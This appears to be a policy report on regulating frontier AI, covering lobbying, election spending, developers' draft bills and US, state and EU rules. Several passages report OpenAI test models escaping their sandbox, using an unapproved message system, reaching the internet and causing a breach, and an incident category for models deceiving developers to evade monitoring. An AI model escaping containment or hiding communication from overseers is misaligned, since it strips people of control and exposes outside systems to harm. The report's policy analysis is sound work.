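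Interviews like these show which kinds of influence informed people have noticed, but not how strong each one is. Agenda-setting may come first because it is the most powerful, or because signs of it are easy to see in speeches and headlines. A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), maps the methods companies use but likewise does not show how often they work. The most common arguments it found were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Some people make those arguments because they believe them.

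Tran and colleagues tested part of the theory quantitatively. They collected the comments that companies, charities, universities and others had sent to ten US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, which suggests that businesses were not overwhelming regulators with evidence. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but when they cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, papers that had not yet gone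 through peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little sign of information capture through public comments alone. They also note that businesses offered little evidence, which is inconsistent with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. However, citations are a poor measure of what developers know that others don't, because a developer's advantage lies in results it has not published. When a company writes "our testing shows", it cites no source and outsiders cannot check the claim.

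The study also doesn't measure whether comments changed anything, and the earlier research it reviews is divided. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another researcher, Love, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love suspects that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

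### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, which also make their spending hard to compare.

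Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its lobbying has grown since then, but older technology companies still spend more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Apple spent $3.1 million in the latest one, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

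These filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. OpenAI's covered safety oversight and cybersecurity tests, but also copyright. Anthropic's included children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres. The filings don't show how much a company spent on frontier safety, or whether it wanted a clause strengthened or removed. The policy researcher Amba Kak, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks the companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry.

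The industry has spent far more on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

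The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's frontier safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Money in this race went to both sides of the regulation debate, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that favours safety rules, has complained that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

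Several donors then pulled back. Meta had put $65 million into four super PACs to support AI-friendly state politicians, apparently because it feared that states would write different rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. It later took back $25 million, or 38%, with one of its committees refunding $22 million in July and August and its California group refunding $3 million in August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Meta called these "adjustments" and would not explain them. Brockman and his wife also cancelled a second planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, which Brockman said had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

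The super PACs' money may have had an effect despite their poor results in November. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces their strategy to the cryptocurrency industry, which used a large fund built up in 2024 to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules. A politician who sees this happen to a colleague may quietly drop a bill, and election results would not show it. Still, by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become, which would have made the threat less frightening.

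### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, would require an outside body to test the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Amodei explained at the time. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a company that trains very large models would be covered only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion.

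On 30 November Amodei went further and proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

1. Developers must assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body, or an outside organisation it has approved, must test and audit models. Officials can stop a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
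3. Independent evaluators must have access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's abilities, and officials can halt models that do not meet them.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable when their carelessness causes harm, even if they obeyed the new rules. Some critics consider the principles too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* reported that Representative Greg Casar responded by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts they could be enforced, because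 a developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little.

OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would turn the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, and large developers would pay for an annual outside audit. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Khan notes that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. The audit would check whether a company had followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop its measurement methods together with developers, although Khan argues that the government could acquire the expertise to do this itself.

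Google and Meta have offered less detail. Google told the White House in March 2025 that it wanted federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI, and argued that developers often can't see or control how their customers use a model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta's election spending suggests that it mainly wants to avoid differing state laws.

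### Why a company might ask for rules

The simplest explanation is that the people who run these companies believe what they say. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and begun moving more than 100 others. A company that only pretended to worry would be less likely to take these steps. But outsiders can't easily measure what the delay cost, and it is partly meant to protect the model from theft, which is in Anthropic's own interest. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. Before going public, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

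David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, offered a harsher explanation in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was harming start-ups. This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, with safety rules as the barrier to competitors. China's Global Times made a similar accusation on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Alberto. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI propose would exempt small start-ups, which counts against Sacks's accusation. But Khan compares the duties to a tollbooth that a growing company reaches just as it becomes a serious rival. Anthropic's threshold of $500 million in revenue is a tenth of the revenue figure for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so Anthropic's framework would impose heavy duties on more mid-sized companies. There is a good safety argument for this, since a mid-sized company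 can train a dangerous model, but it would also suit Anthropic.

In a 2025 paper on what they call "anti-regulatory AI", Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use technical safety work, such as model evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. On this view, developers support mild rules to avoid strict ones. American state legislation is consistent with this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. But legislators also tend to pass whatever arouses the least opposition, so the same pattern could reflect ordinary compromise.

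These explanations can all be true of one company. Its chief executive may fear the technology while its lawyers look for the cheapest way to comply and its sales staff welcome a rival's difficulties. Legislators can't determine which motive is behind a proposal, but they don't need to, because a rule's effects don't depend on who suggested it. In the 1980s DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits on these gases, and it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The limits were still good policy, and the ozone layer is recovering.

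Knowing who made a proposal mainly helps legislators decide what to scrutinize. When a company asks for a duty that would cost it money or limit its freedom, its support is some evidence that the duty is workable. When it asks for an exemption, a higher threshold or a limit on officials' powers, legislators should seek evidence from someone else.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic gave several congressional offices a draft federal bill in the autumn of 2026. Politico reported its contents on 16 October, and the company confirmed that day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft has the same basic structure as the FRONTIER Act, with safety frameworks, reports on new models, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The differences between the two show what Anthropic wanted to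 obtain or prevent.

| Subject | How Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | Officials would have almost no power to write them | Developers, who would keep more control over their safety frameworks |
| Stopping a model | The emergency power would be weaker | Developers, and customers if officials act without good reason |
| Auditors | They would work on a continuing basis, with better access to information | The public, and any official who relies on the audit |
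| Public disclosure | The requirements would be stronger | The public, at little cost to developers that already publish a lot |
| State laws | Federal law would override more of them | Developers that would otherwise face several sets of rules |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. He identified rule-making and the emergency power as the main weaknesses. He also gave the best argument for Anthropic's choices: a president could easily abuse those two powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to fear this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and imposed the June export controls on its models. But Anthropic's choices would also protect a developer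 that was dangerous, and without rule-making Congress would have to pass a new law whenever the testing methods changed.

To stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge in Washington and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for a catastrophe (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers other causes, such as chemical and nuclear weapons.

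Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, considers the standard absurdly high. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his reading that officials would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. The bill does not require the judge to give similar weight to the harm from leaving the model running.

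Anthropic replied through Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, whose statement Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard for using it must not be so high that officials never could. He added that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That is hard to reconcile with press accounts of the text, such as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models*, which reported that it would bar every other federal agency from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. A committee could resolve this by adding a sentence that says which existing powers survive, and Anthropic's response to it would be informative.

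Cimino's claim that the company had learned from the summer's incidents was better supported. The draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, which would restrict Anthropic as much as any other developer. It would also require a report whenever a model escaped its test environment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz objects that the Hugging Face breach came nowhere near $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. That is a fair criticism of the power to stop a model, but OpenAI would apparently have had to report the breach.

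The audit clauses help both sides. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register but would not need a government licence. Bullock fears evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Cimino said Anthropic was still working out how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

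The clause on state laws damaged Anthropic's credibility most. In June the company had written that Congress should override the states only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Bores said the draft failed that test and was weaker than some existing state laws on internal use and reporting times. Cimino promised to revise the clause but said the company had to address the concerns of members who would support a bill only if it limited the states. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

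### Safeguards for consultation

Anthropic's change of position is an argument for publicity. Within days of the leak, lawyers and campaigners had found faults that the company then said it would correct. The midterm elections may explain part of the later change, since they removed much of the political reason for offering to limit the states. A committee could get the same benefit without a leak by publishing any bill text a company gives it, with the company's name attached, and a list of its meetings with lobbyists, including what each one asked for. Existing disclosure is much more limited. British ministers publish their meetings with companies, usually with only a few words on the subject, and the country's statutory register covers consultant lobbyists but not a company's own staff.

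Hearings with opposing witnesses have a basis in economic theory. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a decision-maker with little knowledge can reach a well-informed decision if the interested parties want different things and each can prove what it knows. Each side then reveals the facts the other would prefer to hide. Committees may not hear both sides unless they try to. In a study that Tran and colleagues describe, Furnas and others looked at the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each party, and found that only 5% of the papers had been cited by both sides.

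In AI, the opposing witness may not know the relevant facts. An academic critic can challenge a developer's reasoning but has not seen its unpublished tests. A rival developer is more likely to know what is missing, so a committee could ask Anthropic and OpenAI about each other's proposals. But on questions where all developers want the same thing, such as freedom to choose their own auditors, the committee needs witnesses from outside the industry.

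Written consultation lets more people take part, but Love's findings suggest that an agency can quote a comment without acting on it. Former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency told researchers that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which poorer groups struggle to produce. An agency could offer those groups technical help and explain which comments changed which clauses. The explanation would at least make it easier to see whose advice the agency was taking.

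In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger role for outside groups, which they called "tripartism". They wanted regulators and companies to cooperate, because inspectors who treat every company as an enemy get little help from any of them. But cooperation makes capture easier, so they proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and be able to take a company to court if the regulator would not. Other groups could compete for the role, so a company that won over one group might see it replaced.

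The best evidence for this comes from electricity regulation. Many American states pay for an official advocate to represent consumers when regulators set prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators in those states allowed electricity companies lower profits than regulators elsewhere did, though the states may differ in other ways. California also makes utilities pay the costs of outside groups whose evidence contributes substantially to a decision. But a household's electricity bill is much easier to argue about than the risk from an unreleased model, and an AI group would also need staff who could keep trade secrets and dangerous information confidential.

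Such a group would need money from somewhere other than the developers. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit does not spend the money on elections. The nonprofit may hold its views sincerely, but a committee that invited it to balance Anthropic would hear from an organisation that Anthropic helps to fund. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for this reason. A public body could, for example, collect a levy from large developers and distribute the money.

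Employees can reveal problems that rivals and charities cannot see. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. But employees can recognise fraud as a crime, while an employee who thinks a model is unsafe may simply disagree with a colleague. A whistleblower law for AI should therefore protect people who report a serious danger in good faith, even when the company has broken no rule. It should also cancel contracts that punish former staff for speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its departure papers to take away shares that people had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees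 signs that whistleblower protection could win a large majority from both parties.

Legislatures also need their own experts, and there is direct evidence that a shortage of staff affects who writes the law. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group with many corporate members, supplies state legislators with ready-made bills. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that legislators relied more on these bills in states with short sessions and few staff. An overworked member of Congress who received a competent draft bill from Anthropic would be in much the same position.

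AISI and CAISI can't fill this gap, because they answer to ministers and to the president, whose policies a committee may want to question. Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members of both parties until Congress defunded it in 1995. The office's last annual budget was a little over $20 million, about a quarter of what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

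## Choosing what a first law should require

A first law could require as little of AI developers as publishing a document or as much as giving up a line of research. Lighter duties mainly let officials and the public see what developers are doing. Heavier duties let officials or courts change what developers do, but they do more damage if the law turns out to be mistaken. American states have begun with lighter duties. Brookings, a think tank, describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later rules.

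### Publishing a safety framework

On 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 became the first state law on frontier models to take effect. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides which abilities are dangerous and whether to release a model, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results.

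California's law lets a court enforce promises that developers used to make voluntarily. Zhu found that developers have often weakened their safety frameworks without saying so. A large developer in California must now publish its reasons for such a change, and if it breaks a promise that is still in its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law adds little work because most large developers already publish frameworks and model documentation, which it accepts.

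The main weakness is that each developer writes its own standard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose "barebones" framework complies with the law but describes the company's precautions in cursory, general terms. The law may even encourage vagueness, because a promise to run a specific test is easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures."

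New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase that California's law lacks. The 2026 act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules. The legislature's original version allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP. The final version allows $1 million and $3 million.

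### Incident reporting

An incident-reporting law requires developers to tell officials when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and all three states require notice within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger. The report is short (the date, a description and the reason the incident qualifies), so it takes little work to prepare. Officials can learn from it about a weakness that other developers share.

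How much officials learn depends on what counts as an incident. The three state laws list the same four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
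3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The Hugging Face breach does not fit the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law excludes some tests from the fourth kind, but only those meant to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was meant to make models attack software, so the exclusion does not cover it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was therefore wrong to report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

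So the exclusion probably would not have excused OpenAI from reporting, but the other requirements of the fourth category might have. Breaking out through a software flaw is not obviously deception, although the models' unapproved message system comes closer. OpenAI would also have had to accept that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI owed California a report, but OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and their shorter deadlines would not have changed the outcome because they use the same definitions.

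The result would be different under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is harmed, and requires the developer to report it within 72 hours. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the breach. It might also have had to report in late May, when an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission. Officials could then have asked about the test environment weeks before the attack. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that a model that briefly went online was never out of its control.

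A broad definition of a reportable incident may leave officials with too many trivial reports. Aviation has dealt with this by separating accidents from near misses. American pilots send around 100,000 confidential reports a year to a NASA-run system, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. A frontier AI law could require a brief notice of each near miss and a full report only when an outside system or person was affected. Without a reporting duty, companies that disclose their failures look worse than those that keep quiet. By late July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, but KQED pointed out that other developers may have had them too.

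### Whistleblower protection

Officials can't easily tell whether a framework or an incident report is accurate, but a developer's employees often can. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish an employee who reports a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on their response. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These requirements place little burden on an honest company.

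However, the protection excludes many employees, because it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The new section covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not reports to journalists or independent evaluators.

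New York's act has no whistleblower section, and Lori Trahan's office lists none in its section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act. The June draft had one, but it protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock prefers a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger whether or not the company had broken a law.

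### Mandatory audits

An audit requires a developer to give outsiders access to its records and staff, which costs more than writing a document. Illinois was the first state to require one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

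Officials can learn from this kind of audit whether a company did what it said it would do, but not whether that was enough. For example, an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had fully complied with a vague framework.

The FRONTIER Act would add a second kind of audit for the largest developers, requiring them to retain a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate, with a report at least every six months. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours this because the methods can change without Congress rewriting technical standards. Some in the industry dislike it, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

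The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had declined to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would have halved the risk, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. A better test would also require the developer to have taken every precaution worth its cost. The developer is also likely to be the main source of the $50 billion estimate.

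Audits achieve little if nobody has to act on them. Bullock found that the June draft penalised a company for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but did not clearly require it to fix what the auditor found. The FRONTIER Act tells officials to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which helps if the rules are firm. The audits would also start late. Officials would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence before they had to hire anyone. (Who should choose and license the auditors is a separate problem.)

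### The European duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce severe risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has met, or will meet, the computing threshold, so officials can learn of a powerful model before its release.

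A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. Signatories send the Commission a report on each model's risks. They also report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, with a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. That provision fits the Hugging Face breach better than anything in the state laws, although OpenAI might argue that the code does not cover a research model it never offered in Europe.

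In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It didn't change the main dates for general-purpose models, so headlines about a "delay to the AI Act" can mislead legislators interested in frontier models. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

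The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. But a duty to reduce risk is harder to enforce than a duty to publish a document, because officials must show that the developer's precautions were inadequate, usually with evidence the developer supplied.

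South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a lighter version of the same duty. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer could treat the fine as a minor expense, so the law depends mainly on companies' concern for their reputation.

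| Text | Start date | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly check of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |
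| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not passed | 72 hours | Yearly check of compliance; ongoing check of adequacy for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code | Outside evaluation in most cases under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes but lets the developer choose its precautions. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must prove that the developer was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. The EU's new strict liability rules cover software, including AI, and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They let people injured by a defective product claim compensation, and a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence. Companies can't use the rules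 to recover their own losses, so the rules would not have helped Hugging Face.

California is testing how far older law reaches. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

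The case shows that liability can reach conduct nobody thought to mention in a statute. SB 53 helped preserve this option by stating that its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. But lawsuits come after the event, and the court has yet to decide whether public nuisance, a doctrine more familiar from pollution and blocked roads, covers the testing of an AI model. Developers therefore don't know what standard of care they have to meet. Damages also can't fully compensate for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

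### Approval before release

A licensing law forbids a company to release a model until officials agree. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is not quite a licensing law, because it would require developers to have their most advanced models tested by the Energy Department but not to pass the tests. Developers that refused to take part could not release those models, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill also asks the department to plan a permanent system that could include licences. Anthropic's framework goes further than the bill's testing requirement, since it would let the government block a model that failed.

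New York's legislature tried a milder form in the RAISE Act, which as first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement later, but the final version of the act dropped the ban.

Requiring approval before release gives officials the most control over what reaches the public, but it takes the most time. If a developer has a new model ready every 120 days and each approval takes 60, customers will be without its best model half the time. Officials also have a reason to be slow, since the public will blame them for a dangerous model they approved but may never notice the benefits of one they held back. They would need a standard for passing, but current tests are better at revealing dangerous abilities than at ruling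 them out.

To cover incidents during testing, such as those in July, the law would also have to require approval for some training or internal use, as Amodei now proposes. Officials would then supervise a company's daily research, which takes far more staff than checking a finished product.

### Bans on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Alex Sobel's bill in the House of Commons would prohibit superintelligence too. Supporters argue that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to correct, so governments should not wait to impose fines after an incident.

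The main legal difficulty is defining what the ban covers. Britain's 2001 ban on human reproductive cloning made it an offence to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Anyone can tell in advance whether an act breaks that rule. But a developer may not know that a system exceeds human intelligence until after training it, so a ban has to rely on earlier signs. Broad signs catch useful products, as the libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). If the signs are narrow, a developer can train a dangerous system that avoids each listed trait.

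In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This targets the activity that worries AISI's directors most, but it also needs a dividing line. Claude models already do most of the work on about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks, and legislators would have to decide whether the offence begins when AI does half the work, when it does nine-tenths, or when people stop checking it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be easier to enforce because it depends on a date.

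A national ban also stops only what happens within the country or what its government can influence abroad. Most frontier training happens in the United States and China, so Sobel's bill would prevent little by itself and would mainly commit Britain to seeking a treaty. An American ban would affect most of the leading companies, but if China did not follow, the United States would give up its lead without removing the danger.

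### Whom the law covers

Most of these texts combine a computing threshold with a minimum for revenue or research spending, to spare small companies. SB 53 applies some duties to any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and the rest only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's framework sets the same $500 million minimum for AI revenue, but would also cover developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Three hypothetical companies show how much these choices matter.

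- **Alder**, a large American incumbent, trained its model with 10²⁷ operations. It earns $20 billion a year and spends $10 billion on AI research.
- **Birch**, a small American firm, used efficient methods and only 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It earns $40 million and spends $200 million, but its model is as good as Alder's at breaking into computers.
- **Cedar**, a foreign company, used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and lets anyone download its model. It earns $300 million and spends $1.2 billion.

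| Company | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Every duty | Every duty | Every duty, including ongoing assessment |
| Birch | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cedar | Basic transparency report and incident reports; no framework | Every duty, because of its research spending | Framework, yearly audit and registration |

None of the three texts covers Birch, the company for which a new law might make the most difference. If Birch offered its model in the EU, the rules there would cover it, because the model's training exceeded 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

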